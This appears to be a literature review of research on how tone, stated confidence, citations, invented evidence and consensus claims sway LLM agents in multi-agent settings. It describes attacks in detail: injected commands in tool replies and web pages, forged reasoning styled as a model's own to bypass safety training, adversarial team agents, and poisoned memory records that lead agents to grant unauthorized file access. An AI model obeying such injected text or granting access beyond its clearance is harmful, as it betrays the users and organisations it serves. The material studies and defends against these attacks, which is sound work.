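confidence-weighted persuasion override rate = sum of cᵢ over the questions the judge got wrong ÷ sum of cᵢ over all questions

Here cᵢ is the judge's combined confidence on question i. It is the judge's rating divided by 5, multiplied by the higher of the model's probabilities for the two answers. A rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

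Suppose a judge gets 3 of 10 questions wrong, for an unweighted rate of 30%. If its combined confidence is 0.9 on each wrong answer and 0.6 on each right one, the weighted rate is 2.7 ÷ (2.7 + 4.2), or 39%. If those values are 0.4 and 0.8, the weighted rate is 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 5.6), or 18%. The measure shows how sure the judge is when it makes a mistake. The formula doesn't include the speaker's confidence, and the experiment doesn't vary it, since the agent with the false answer always sounds certain.

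Agarwal and Khanna gave both speakers the same word limit and varied it from 30 to 300. For most models, the weighted rate was lowest at limits of 90 to 120 words. At higher limits, it rose again for some models, including Mistral 7B, but stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B.

The main weakness of the design is that the emotional speaker always defends the false answer and the neutral speaker always defends the correct one. When the judge errs, the cause may be the tone, or the false answer may be a misconception already present in the model. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed a neutral defence of the false answer and an emotional defence of the correct one. Their results show that forceful false arguments can mislead small models, but not that the forceful tone caused the errors.

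Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, ran the best-controlled of these tests on agents in conversation with one another. Seven agents played Werewolf, a game in which two players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them and vote them out. Before speaking, an agent recorded its message, such as a suspicion about a particular player, in a fixed format and then turned the record into a sentence. The researchers rewrote only the sentence. The rewriter had to keep the claim, the reasons and the degree of certainty, and the speaker stayed the same. They then replayed the day from a saved point in the game and compared the other players' votes, night actions and 1-to-10 ratings of one another's reliability.

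The researchers also replayed the game with the wording unchanged, because the model behind the agents can respond differently to identical prompts. In these replays, 14–16% of the votes changed. Without this control, the researchers would have mistaken random variation for an effect of wording.

Across 30 games and 4,335 replays, changing the style or tone of a speaker's message had no detectable effect on how much the reliability scores changed. In one set of replays, simpler and more elaborate vocabulary and sentences each changed about 4 percentage points more votes than a neutral paraphrase, but the difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In the other set, the speaker was either blunt or friendly, with phrases that stressed common ground, and votes changed no more than in the control. The average change in reliability scores stayed within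 0.03 points of the control in every condition, so the experiment was precise enough to rule out a substantial effect on trust.

The result comes from only one model in one game, and the blunt condition was a weak test because 88% of the relevant statements were already blunt. Li and colleagues left out forms of politeness that rely on hedging, since these would also have changed the stated confidence. Two researchers disagreed considerably about whether the polite and blunt rewrites preserved the meaning.

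The contrast with Zhan and colleagues' 18-point gap suggests that part of that gap comes from changes in evidence and certainty that accompanied the change in style, although the tasks and models also differ. The ranking of styles is also unsettled. Li and colleagues report that *Sounding vs. Being an Expert* (Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi, 2026) found that some models accept false claims more readily in a formal, sophisticated style, whereas professors misled Zhan and colleagues' agents less than plain news did.

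### Tone and instructions

When the injected content is an instruction, its style can also affect which role the model attributes it to. To reproduce the case where a tool's reply contains an instruction, Ye and colleagues put the users' messages from 200 real conversations inside the tags for tool results, then applied the classifiers described in the first section. The estimated probability of "user" stayed between 76% and 88% across four models, although it should have dropped to almost zero if the tags determined the role. The probability of "tool" never exceeded 20%.

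Ye and colleagues then used this confusion in an attack. They added invented reasoning to harmful requests. This reasoning imitated the style of the target model's private reasoning and concluded that the model should comply. The attack succeeded in about 60% of attempts across six OpenAI models. Without the added reasoning, the models complied with at most 4% of the same requests. The quality of the argument made little difference, as absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%.

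To isolate the effect of style, the researchers had another model rephrase the invented reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the target model's characteristic phrasing. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%, and the estimated probability that the target model treated the passage as its own reasoning fell from 79% to 29%. Because the request, argument and tags stayed the same, this is much stronger evidence about style than the comparison of news, professors and rumours. However, it concerns only the target model's own style, so it provides little evidence about whether an angry or formal message is more persuasive than a calm or casual one.

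An attacker can also affect the perceived role without imitating anyone's style. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues hid a fixed command to upload a private file in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They varied only the surrounding text, which in some versions simply stated that the command came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the model's activations were least similar to those for user text, and 70% of the time in the group where they were most similar.

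Neither experiment involved messages between agents. A peer's message might gain influence in the same way if it matched the style of the receiving agent's own reasoning, since Batra and colleagues found that agents more readily adopt an answer labelled as their own. However, the label alone produced that effect, and nobody has compared the effects of labels and style in a debate.

Rashidi compared four ways of framing an injected instruction in the first tool reply that GPT-4o-mini read. The requested action and its target were the same in each of the 20 scenarios. The instruction succeeded in 5 scenarios (25%) as a plain request, 11 (55%) when it presented the action as helpful to the user, 12 (60%) when it claimed authority or urgency, and 15 (75%) when it assigned the agent a new role.

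Rashidi reports no statistically significant differences, but tested each framing only against authority. The plain request came closest to significance (p = 0.054). Applying the same test to the highest and lowest results, 15 and 5 successes out of 20, gives p ≈ 0.004, which remains below 0.05 after correcting for all six possible comparisons. The data therefore support a difference between assigning a role and making a plain request, at least for this model.

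The three more successful framings differ from the plain request in content as well as tone. They add content such as a benefit, a claim of authority or a new role, while the plain request gives no reason. The effect of framing may also disappear on models that resist more strongly. Rashidi tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in the same 20 scenarios, using only the authority framing, and the attack never succeeded. Haiku called no tools in 9 scenarios and so never read the instruction, but in the other 11 it used at least one tool and still did not comply.

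### Rewriting messages in a neutral style

If style can help an attack, a system could neutralize the style before the agent reads the text. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) tested this remedy on harmful requests from users. They first had GPT-4.1 rewrite the requests in eleven emotional or social styles, such as fearful, curious or polite, which made 16 models more likely to comply. They then had GPT-4.1 rewrite each request in a neutral style before the models read it.

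The filter lowered the success rate on every model. On the 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts, Llama 3.3 70B gave a harmful response to 10.5% of the original requests, 63.0% of the restyled ones and 14.0% of the filtered ones. For GPT-4o mini, the rates were 9.0%, 28.0% and 11.5%. In both cases, the filter removed most of the increase that the styles caused.

Panda and Rai take the drop as causal evidence that style drives much of the attacks' success. The results from JailbreakHub, a collection of existing prompts written to get around safety training, make this less certain. Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful responses to 59.6% of the original prompts and 73.1% of the restyled versions, but only 14.6% after filtering. If the filter had only undone the restyling, the rate should have returned to about 60%. The much lower rate suggests that the filter also removed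 some of the prompts' other manipulative content, which is useful for defence but makes the effect of style harder to isolate.

The test was also favourable to the filter. The same model added the styles, removed them and judged whether the responses were harmful. Every exchange was a single request and response, and no attacker revised a request to get past the filter. Panda and Rai did not test the filter on tool results or messages between agents. In those settings, it would have to preserve legitimate requests and expressions of doubt while reading text from an attacker, who could aim an instruction at the filter itself.

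Rewriting content in a neutral style is most promising against injected instructions that depend on imitating a role, because these succeeded far less often when Ye and colleagues removed the imitated style. But a filter that turned a hedged rumour into a plain statement of fact might make an injected false claim more convincing, since neutral news misled Zhan and colleagues' agents more often than rumours did.

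## Stated confidence

Stated confidence is how certain a message's sender says it is or sounds. A filter that turns a hedged rumour into a plain statement raises it. Stated confidence is separate from the sender's accuracy and from the receiving agent's confidence afterwards. An agent can claim to be 95% sure and be right half the time. A peer may then adopt that agent's answer but be less sure of it than it was of its own earlier answer.

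### Useful from honest agents, free to fake

A sender is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. If one calibrated sender gives an answer with 90% confidence and another gives a different answer with 60%, the receiving agent has good reason to prefer the first. According to *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026), several debate methods rely on this when they show each agent's confidence to the other agents, or to a program that combines the answers, so that more reliable claims can count for more.

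An attacker can freely claim any level of confidence. Suppose honest agents are right on 95% of the answers they mark as 95% certain. If an adversarial agent that is always wrong sends a third of all answers marked this way, only 63% of the marked answers are right (two-thirds of 95%). To correct for this, the receiving agent would need to know each sender's real track record, not just a description of it in the prompt.

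Stated confidence is often a poor guide to correctness, even without an attacker. In the debates studied in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, agents stated an average confidence of 99.45% when their first answer was correct and 97.20% when it was wrong. Across all 24,500 answers, their stated confidence was about 99%, but only 75% of the answers were correct. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) therefore trains agents to give calibrated scores. It separately trains them to use other agents' scores, because an agent may ignore or misuse even a well-calibrated score.

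A hedge also helps only if it falls on a wrong statement. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this in a task pairing people with an AI system. When the researchers placed hedges on exactly the turns that were wrong, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for correct turns. When the system hedged according to its own uncertainty, 13 of its 42 hedges fell on correct turns, and acceptance did not change significantly.

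In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect, and each was more likely to change its answer when its opponent was more confident. More confident opponents may also have had better arguments, and the study cannot separate the effect of confidence from that of argument quality.

### The same estimate in four wordings

In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) presented eight open-weight models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters with the same estimate, stated with different degrees of certainty. Each test began with a conversation in which the model appeared to have estimated the probability that a claim was true. The model then read another participant's estimate and gave an updated one. The 45 claims were divided equally among facts, popular myths and open questions.

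The peer's number appeared in four wordings: alone, stated with certainty, stated as a guess, or accompanied by extra neutral words. The last version was the longest, so it could show whether length alone had an effect. In a control, the model was only asked to reconsider. The wording expresses how sure the peer is of its estimate, and the estimate is itself a degree of confidence in the claim, so a peer can be certain that a claim has a 50% probability.

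Dhayalkar measured the peer's influence as a weight:

weight = (new estimate − old estimate) ÷ (peer's estimate − old estimate)

If an agent estimates 20%, reads a peer's estimate of 80%, and moves to 50%, the weight is the 30-point shift divided by the 60-point gap, or 0.5. A weight of 1 means the agent fully adopts the peer's estimate, and a negative weight means its own estimate moves further from the peer's.

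The models changed their estimates even in the control, which had no peer. Much of Gemma-2-9B's apparent resistance to peers may be this drift. Although 24% of updates moved away from a peer that disagreed by at least 30 points, only 5% of all its updates both left the range between the two estimates and went against the model's drift in the control.

The wording changed the weight for most models. To see how such changes accumulate, Dhayalkar simulated groups of 10,000 agents that responded as the real models had. Each agent read one random neighbour's estimate in each of 30 rounds, and all agents in a group used the same wording. The table shows the average probability the agents gave the claims after the final round.

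| Model | Number only | Certain | Guessing | Longer, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 94.6% | 77.7% | 95.8% | 95.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 90.4% | 94.6% | 87.3% | 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.5% | 29.9% | 60.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.3% | 48.1% | 48.8% | 73.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 81.1% | 48.4% | 53.2% | 70.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3% | 35.0% | 49.4% | 54.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.3% | 41.7% | 46.2% | 52.2% |
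| Gemma-2-9B | 62.6% | 48.0% | 38.9% | 65.5% |

Compared with giving the number alone, wording that expressed certainty shifted the result by 4 to 33 points, and wording that presented the number as a guess shifted it by 1 to 28. The longer neutral wording shifted it by at most 10 points, so length does not explain most of the effect. How the agents were connected explained almost none of the variation in the final averages.

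However, the results do not show that sounding certain makes a claim more convincing. On five of the eight models, the certain and guessing wordings both lowered the average. The averages also combine one fact, two myths and one open question, so a lower figure could mean the agents rejected a myth or doubted a fact. Dhayalkar checked the simulation against groups of 12 real agents, but only with the number alone, so the effects of wording on whole groups of real agents remain untested.

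### How a remark becomes a stored fact

The stated confidence of a claim can also increase after the sender has written it. Many agents keep information between sessions in a memory tool, which uses a language model to extract short facts from conversations. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) traces what happens to a remark during this extraction.

In one example, a user mentions a broken coffee machine and adds in passing that a colleague, Alice, became an administrator the previous Friday. The memory tool mem0 records as a fact that Alice was promoted to admin around 19 June 2026, and drops the coffee machine and the casual tone. In a later session, an agent that controls file access receives such a record and must grant Alice's requests, deny them or escalate them without deciding. Her real clearance only lets her view files. With a record made from a similar remark, all five models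 that Kwon tested granted every unauthorised request that an administrator's clearance would cover.

Kwon describes these remarks as hedged, but none of the five tested on mem0 contains an explicit hedge such as "probably". The tool removed their casual setting and often their source. In a control that stored each remark word for word, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped granting the unauthorised requests, but the other four models granted as many as before.

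In a test involving twelve invented people, Zep, a memory tool that stores facts as a graph, never turned "probably" into a flat fact, but it did this to "rumor has it" in 11 cases and dropped the source of an attributed claim in all 12. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) cites work by Kwon in which 55% of the records made from conversational hearsay no longer showed how well established the claim was, compared with 7% of those made from business email. Some systems remove hedges deliberately. *CIG* (2026), a method for measuring how much each turn adds to a discussion, instructs its extraction model to leave them out.

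The same process causes errors without an attacker. Kwon also built sessions in which Alice's promotion had been real but was later revoked. When the conversation included the correction, mem0 and another tool, LangMem, updated the record and the agent granted no unauthorized requests. When the revocation happened outside the conversation, the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

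### Hedges, labels and warnings

Kwon put the false claim about Alice directly into the prompt to find out which wordings agents discount. The table shows the share of all requests that each model wrongly granted. The highest possible share is 81%, because the other requests were either legitimate or beyond an administrator's clearance.

| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
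|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Attributed to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Attributed to an official record | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Reportedly" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Kwon concludes that agents respond to the confidence of the wording and not to the source. The effect of confidence is well supported. The evidence on source is limited because the flat statement had already reached the maximum rate, so a false reference to an official record could not have raised it. The table shows that naming an ordinary user as the source gave little protection, except on Haiku. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) found something similar with three models on HotpotQA,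 a set of questions that require several facts. Whether a wrong answer was attributed to a teammate, a tool or nobody had no detectable effect on its adoption. In other studies, stronger labels, such as a track record or a panel of experts, had large effects.

Hedging a claim with "reportedly" had almost the same effect as stating it flatly. Kwon compared the reasons three models gave for granting requests worded this way. GPT-4o mini and Llama never discussed the hedge and often restated the claim as fact. In 18 of 19 cases, Sonnet noted that nobody had verified the record but still granted the request. Kwon leaves the cause open. If these reasons are a fair guide, some models overlook the word, while others notice it and accept weak evidence. "Reportedly" also implies that a source exists, which may make the claim more credible to the models.

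The effect of related phrases varied by model. "I heard" led to no wrong grants on Sonnet, but on Llama it led to as many as a flat statement did. Hearsay had much less effect on the newer GPT-5.4, which averaged 5% wrong grants across three such wordings, although the smaller GPT-5.4-mini still reached 41%.

Developers might try to restore the missing doubt by labeling the record as unverified. In another test of the access agent, this reduced wrong grants from 77% to 18% on Sonnet and 33% on Haiku, but only to 71% on Llama, and had no effect on GPT-4o mini and Qwen. Kwon argues that a label leaves the flat statement intact, whereas a hedge within the sentence changes the claim itself. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In a task where agents approved expenses, a note that the budget figure had never been reconciled eliminated GPT-4o mini's wrong approvals in one experiment, but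 a longer note with the same meaning left them at 66% in another.

A stronger warning told the agents that the record was unreliable and that they should escalate any decision that depended on it. Wrong grants fell to zero on all five models. But the agents also escalated every decision when the record was correct, because it was their only evidence. When Kwon gave three of the models an accurate staff directory as well, they made every decision correctly.

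Telling the memory tool to preserve hedges lowered wrong grants based on hearsay from 45% to 10%, and agents still acted on statements that had been confident from the start. The instruction helps prevent hedges from being dropped by accident, but an attacker can get around it by stating a lie confidently.

### Committed and undecided peers

A group can express how confident it is by how many of its members take a position. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then answer again after reading short messages from six simulated peers. The messages gave answers without reasons.

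They use Hu and Qu's harmful revision rate (correct answers that became wrong) and add a beneficial revision rate, the share of initially wrong answers that became correct. In the baseline, three of the six peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. When all six gave the same wrong answer, harmful revision rose from 15.6% to 62.9%. When all six were correct, beneficial revision rose from 32.7% to 51.5%.

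Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, but the baseline exaggerates the contrast. It already includes three correct peers, so changing to six correct peers adds three correct votes, while changing to six wrong peers removes three correct votes and has all six peers choose the same wrong option. The questions that models first get wrong are also likely to be harder, as the researchers point out.

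*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) includes a baseline without peers. On TruthfulQA, agents endorsed a false answer in 14.2% of cases with no peers, 9.0% after reading only correct peers and 32.6% after reading only wrong ones. Unanimous wrong peers clearly do harm, but whether they are more influential than unanimous correct ones depends on the measure. In percentage points, wrong peers had a much larger effect, a rise of 18.4 compared with a fall of 5.2. As a share of the cases that could change, correct peers had the larger effect. They removed more than a third of the false endorsements, while wrong peers added false endorsements in about a fifth of the cases that had none.

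In a second experiment, Qu and colleagues varied how many of the six peers committed to an answer, while the others said they were unsure. The committed peers were split evenly between correct and wrong answers.

| Committed peers | Answers that changed | Change in the model's own confidence (scale of 1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3% | −2.93 |
| 2 | 31.2% | −0.90 |
| 4 | 31.5% | −0.54 |
| 6 | 34.9% | −0.33 |

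The reported results here give only total changes, so they do not show whether adding committed peers did more harm or more good. The share of changed answers rose from 7.4% with no committed peers to 31.4% with six on Qwen2.5-7B, but fell from 44.0% to 39.4% on Llama-3.1-8B.

The models lost the most confidence when nobody proposed an answer and every peer expressed doubt. An adversarial agent might therefore unsettle others without making a claim they could check. The experiment had no condition in which the models simply answered again, so some of the lost confidence and changed answers may come from the models being asked twice.

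Following a unanimous group did not make the models more certain either. After changing a correct answer to a wrong one, they lost an average of 0.46 points of confidence when their peers were unanimous and 0.39 when their peers were divided. In *CRAwDAD*, by contrast, models that changed their answer often became more confident. Those models exchanged arguments, which could explain the difference. In either case, an agent's confidence in an adopted answer is a poor indicator of whether it has checked the answer.

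Asking the models to reason step by step made them harder for peers to influence, whether the peers were right or wrong. Harmful revision fell from 63.9% to 36.5% when peers were unanimously wrong, and beneficial revision fell from 52.7% to 32.5% when peers were unanimously correct.

### Falsehoods presented as consensus

In *Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an adversarial member of a team of GPT-4o mini agents presented false information as established knowledge or expert agreement. In one illustration, it recommends a nonexistent software library as if it were a standard choice, and the team writes code that cannot run.

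Xie and colleagues tested teams on 100 questions from each dataset in three arrangements: open discussion among equals followed by a vote, a coordinator that assigns the work, and a hierarchy of analyst, solvers and validator. The table shows the share of tasks the team completed correctly without and with the adversarial agent.

| Task | Discussion | Coordinator | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 84% → 55% | 72% → 61% | 76% → 66% |
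| Biographies (factual writing) | 70% → 45% | 63% → 52% | 64% → 53% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96% → 67% | 93% → 84% | 94% → 73% |
| Arithmetic | 62% → 48% | 63% → 50% | 71% → 57% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 85% → 76% | 76% → 70% | 84% → 76% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder multiple choice) | 58% → 51% | 57% → 51% | 66% → 57% |

The losses were largest in open discussion on programming, writing and school mathematics. They were close to the margin of error on the two multiple-choice sets. Part of every loss may come from the adversarial agent taking an honest contributor's place, regardless of what it says.

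The researchers also built a detector that looks for changes in an agent's apparent personality and questions the agent. They ran it on the MMLU conversations and scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged agents that were adversarial) and recall (the share of adversarial agents that it flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Falsehoods were harder to detect when they were presented as consensus. The detector's F1 for these attacks was between 71% and 73%. In the coordinator arrangement, its precision was 77% and its recall 66%, so it missed about a third of the adversarial agents. In the same arrangement, F1 exceeded 89% for an agent that confidently stated invented facts without claiming consensus. Xie and colleagues do not report how much damage that agent did, so they do not show that claiming consensus made the falsehoods more persuasive.

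### Separating certainty from content

Kwon and Dhayalkar come closest to isolating the effect of stated confidence, because each kept the claim or number fixed and changed only the words around it. Both found that agents respond to the wording, but only Kwon's results show a consistent direction, in which agents accept hedged claims less often than unhedged ones. That effect still depends on the task. When approving expenses, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 72B relied on a figure described as "probably" right as often as on one stated without hedging.

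The other experiments changed more than certainty. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, undecided peers gave no answer, while committed peers used phrases ranging from a firm choice to a leaning, but the researchers did not compare these phrases. In Hu and Qu's test, named people said they were "fairly sure", while numbered people made their assertions without qualification. The named version misled the models more often, but the two versions differed in both names and stated certainty.

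Even if two messages were otherwise identical, adding "probably" to one would change its meaning, because the word signals incomplete evidence. It may therefore be sensible for an agent to discount a hedged claim. But an attacker can exploit the agent's trust in unhedged claims to block legitimate requests as well as to gain access. Kwon reversed the access test by giving Alice an administrator's clearance and placing a false claim in the prompt that she could only view files. When the claim was unhedged, all three models tested denied every legitimate request. When it included "probably" or "rumor has it", Sonnet and Llama denied none, but GPT-4o mini still denied them all.

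## Apparent evidence

A message can also include reasons, data, documents or citations for its claim. This material is apparent evidence, whether or not it supports the claim. In Batra and colleagues' debates, a peer's reasoning swayed receiving agents more than its bare answer did, so an attacker has an incentive to include reasoning.

Apparent evidence can mislead in four ways. An attacker can invent facts, studies or expert statements. A citation can name an author and a journal without giving any of the source's content. Someone can select and order true statements so that they suggest a false conclusion. Several messages can repeat one source, so that they look like independent agreement. Checking each statement separately could expose invented evidence or a fake citation, but not a misleading arrangement of true statements or the shared source behind several messages.

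### Invented evidence

*Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (2024) made an early case that invented evidence is dangerous. Ju, Wang and colleagues planned an attack in which one agent spreads a false fact through a group chat, and they first tested whether evidence makes single models more likely to accept such a fact. They used 1,000 facts from each of two collections, CounterFact and zsRE, which pair real facts with false alternatives. The models answered each question with no added text, after reading the false answer alone, or after reading it with supporting evidence that the same model had invented. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer.

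| Model and question set | No help | False answer alone | False answer with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, CounterFact | 1.5% | 47.7% | 87.1% |
| Vicuna 7B, zsRE | 5.2% | 71.2% | 88.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, CounterFact | 1.4% | 75.7% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, zsRE | 5.1% | 87.4% | 85.9% |
| Gemma 7B, CounterFact | 1.0% | 96.0% | 96.7% |
| Gemma 7B, zsRE | 4.3% | 90.5% | 97.4% |

Adding evidence increased acceptance of false answers most where the answer alone often failed. Gemma already repeated nearly every false answer without evidence, so there was little room for an increase. Llama 3 showed no increase on zsRE, and when the false answers were biased or harmful, evidence lowered its acceptance on that dataset from 66.0% to 59.2%. The evidence also made the prompt longer, and the researchers did not test longer text without evidence.

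For the group chat, Ju and colleagues trained one agent to prefer long answers with evidence to short ones and edited its parameters so that it treated the false fact as true. The agent then talked with four honest agents for three rounds. They report that the training increased the spread of false facts, by 15–20% on Vicuna. The preferred answer was always the longer one, so this result can't separate the effect of evidence from that of length either.

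Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, examined how polished the evidence has to be. GPT-4.1 turned news articles into 4,800 false claims in eight subject areas, ranging from overt falsehoods to subtle distortions of the original article. The same model then produced the evidence in three roles. A planner drafted several items for each claim, a reviewer looked for conflicts with widely known facts, and a refiner rewrote the items to remove those conflicts but keep the misleading message. The reviewer and refiner repeated their steps over several rounds.

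The tested models read a claim with its evidence and rated its credibility from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). These are the average ratings for the subtle distortions:

| Model | No evidence | First drafts | One round of refinement | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 3.80 | 4.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
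| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.55 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.69 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-Turbo, reasoning on | 2.03 | 2.15 | 3.71 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-Turbo, reasoning off | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 3.36 |

The first drafts made little difference and lowered some ratings. A single round of refinement produced most of the improvement, and the gains became small after three rounds.

Wan and colleagues report that refined evidence raised ratings by an average of 93.0% across all models and difficulty levels. Such percentages are hard to interpret because the scale starts at 1. In points, the average rating rose from about 1.8 to 3.4, or from clear disbelief to slightly above the midpoint. A single item of evidence from the third round raised GPT-5's rating by 85.4%, and each further item added less than the one before.

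The invented evidence also affected advice. The researchers asked 800 practical questions, such as whether the user needs a vaccination, with and without it. GPT-5's advice changed in 29% of cases and Qwen2.5-72B's in 37.6%. GPT-5 often replaced cautious suggestions with potentially harmful ones. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between two answers to the same question, like the votes that changed in Li and colleagues' unaltered replays.

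Whether a message needs good reasoning to mislead an agent depends on the agent's task. Ju and colleagues' small models repeated false answers backed by unrefined evidence, but similarly small and old models ignored the first drafts of Wan and colleagues' evidence in *The Facade of Truth*. Ju and colleagues asked a question and put the answer in the prompt, while Wan and colleagues asked directly whether a claim was credible. An agent looking for an answer in its prompt may accept weak support that it would reject if asked to judge the claim. To persuade an agent that is judging credibility, the evidence must at least not obviously conflict with what the model knows.

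Wan and colleagues tested only false claims, which limits how well the ratings measure the models' judgment. Human experts found 89.5% of the invented items credible. A careful reader who can't look anything up should become more confident in an unfamiliar claim after reading credible evidence for it, so the higher ratings are not in themselves a sign of poor reasoning. As a remedy, the researchers propose having another model first describe the deceptive intent behind each item. These warnings lowered the ratings by between 8.4% and 40.9% on average, depending on the models, but without true claims in the test, nobody can tell whether the warnings would lower belief in those just as much.

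### Citations without content

A citation such as "Smith et al., 2019" with a journal name indicates to an agent that a source exists, but not what it found. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, measured the effect of such citations with about 110,000 claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine, half of them true and half false. They attached either a real citation or one with an invented combination of author, venue and year, and also presented each claim without a citation. A judge model that knew the correct answer decided whether each response contained false information.

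They tested seven models and compared them on a balanced sample of 15,000 prompts. Their most surprising result concerns true claims. Adding a fabricated citation made every model more likely to get them wrong, typically by denying a correct fact:

| Model | Errors on true claims with a fabricated citation | Increase over no citation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | 22.29 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 37.3% | 19.64 |
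| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 14.98 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | 10.20 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | 3.81 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | 3.66 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | 3.23 |

Khurana and colleagues state that true claims with fabricated citations produced the highest error rate in every model, but their own baselines show higher rates for two of the seven. Without any citation, Gemma 3 4B got 42.2% of false claims wrong and DeepSeek V3.2 got 19.4% wrong, both higher than those models' error rates in the table.

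Even real citations did harm, increasing errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by 2.77 points on DeepSeek and 15.57 on GPT-5.4 mini.

On false claims, fabricated citations reduced errors by 6.5 to 13.9 points for Llama, GPT-5.4 mini and Haiku, and increased them by up to 4.6 points for Phi-4 Mini and the two Gemma models. The citations had almost no effect on DeepSeek.

With a citation attached, the first three models rejected more true claims and more false ones, which suggests that they responded as if the citation were suspicious. Khurana and colleagues instead describe the harm to true claims as a failure of reasoning under authority pressure. If the models did respond with suspicion, a bare citation would not help an attacker get a false claim past them, but it could help discredit a true one, much as hedged wording did in Zhan and colleagues' small test.

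The models may have been suspicious because many citations did not fit the claims. By design, half came from a different field. The researchers had no suitable real citations for general knowledge, so they used ones from science, medicine and law. Fabricated citations did the most damage on general knowledge claims, where Llama and Haiku got more than 77% of the true claims wrong. But poor fit can't be the whole explanation, because whether the fields matched made no difference to Haiku, which was among the models that citations harmed most.

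Citations increased errors least in law, where many of the increases were not statistically significant. DeepSeek got 7.0% of legal claims wrong when the citation was also legal and 35.7% when it came from another field. All seven models made more errors on legal claims when the citation came from another field. Khurana and colleagues suggest that case names and reporter abbreviations mark the text as specialised and lead the models to require more evidence. They also note that errors on legal claims were rare to begin with.

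Venue prestige had no consistent effect. The researchers sorted 480 venues into four tiers, and error rates with fabricated citations differed between tiers by only 0.5 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. No model's error rate rose or fell steadily from the lowest tier to the highest, either overall or within a domain. Batra and colleagues similarly found that a professor's title had only a weak effect on two of their three models. The prestigious venues in Zhan and colleagues' fake papers may therefore have added little to the papers' success.

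The position of the citation mattered more, with error rates varying by 4 to 17 points between formats. Opening a sentence with "According to" and the source was one of the two most harmful formats for five of the seven models, and giving only a name and year was the least harmful for six.

### True fragments arranged to mislead

An attacker may be able to mislead an agent using only true information. After the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo, true reports placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet at the scene early on and later confirmed his death. An agent that read these reports in sequence inferred that he was the first victim, although none of them stated the order of the deaths.

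The example comes from two papers by largely the same researchers. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the attack, and *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) extended it. Both use rumours from the same six news events, the same 14 models and the same comparison of attack procedures, and their main acceptance rates are almost identical. These results therefore count as one experiment. The second paper adds tests that remove or move individual posts, artificial cases in which the truth is known, and a monitor.

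In the attack, GPT-4.1-mini plays three roles. A writer selects true material and drafts an account that makes a rumour plausible without asserting it. An editor divides the draft into short posts and orders them, and a director checks the facts and sends weak versions back. The finished posts appear under different account names. Another agent, the analyst, reads the posts and writes a report before it learns what the rumour is. It then decides whether the posts support the rumour.

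Across 1,090 rumours, with five runs each, the analysts accepted the rumour in about 74% of runs on the eight proprietary models and 70% on the six open-weight ones. Rates for individual models ranged from 42.4% on Claude 4.5 Haiku to 91.5% on the older Claude 3 Haiku. In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, the analysts both accepted the rumour and stated a confidence of 0.8 or more in the initial report in at least half of the runs.

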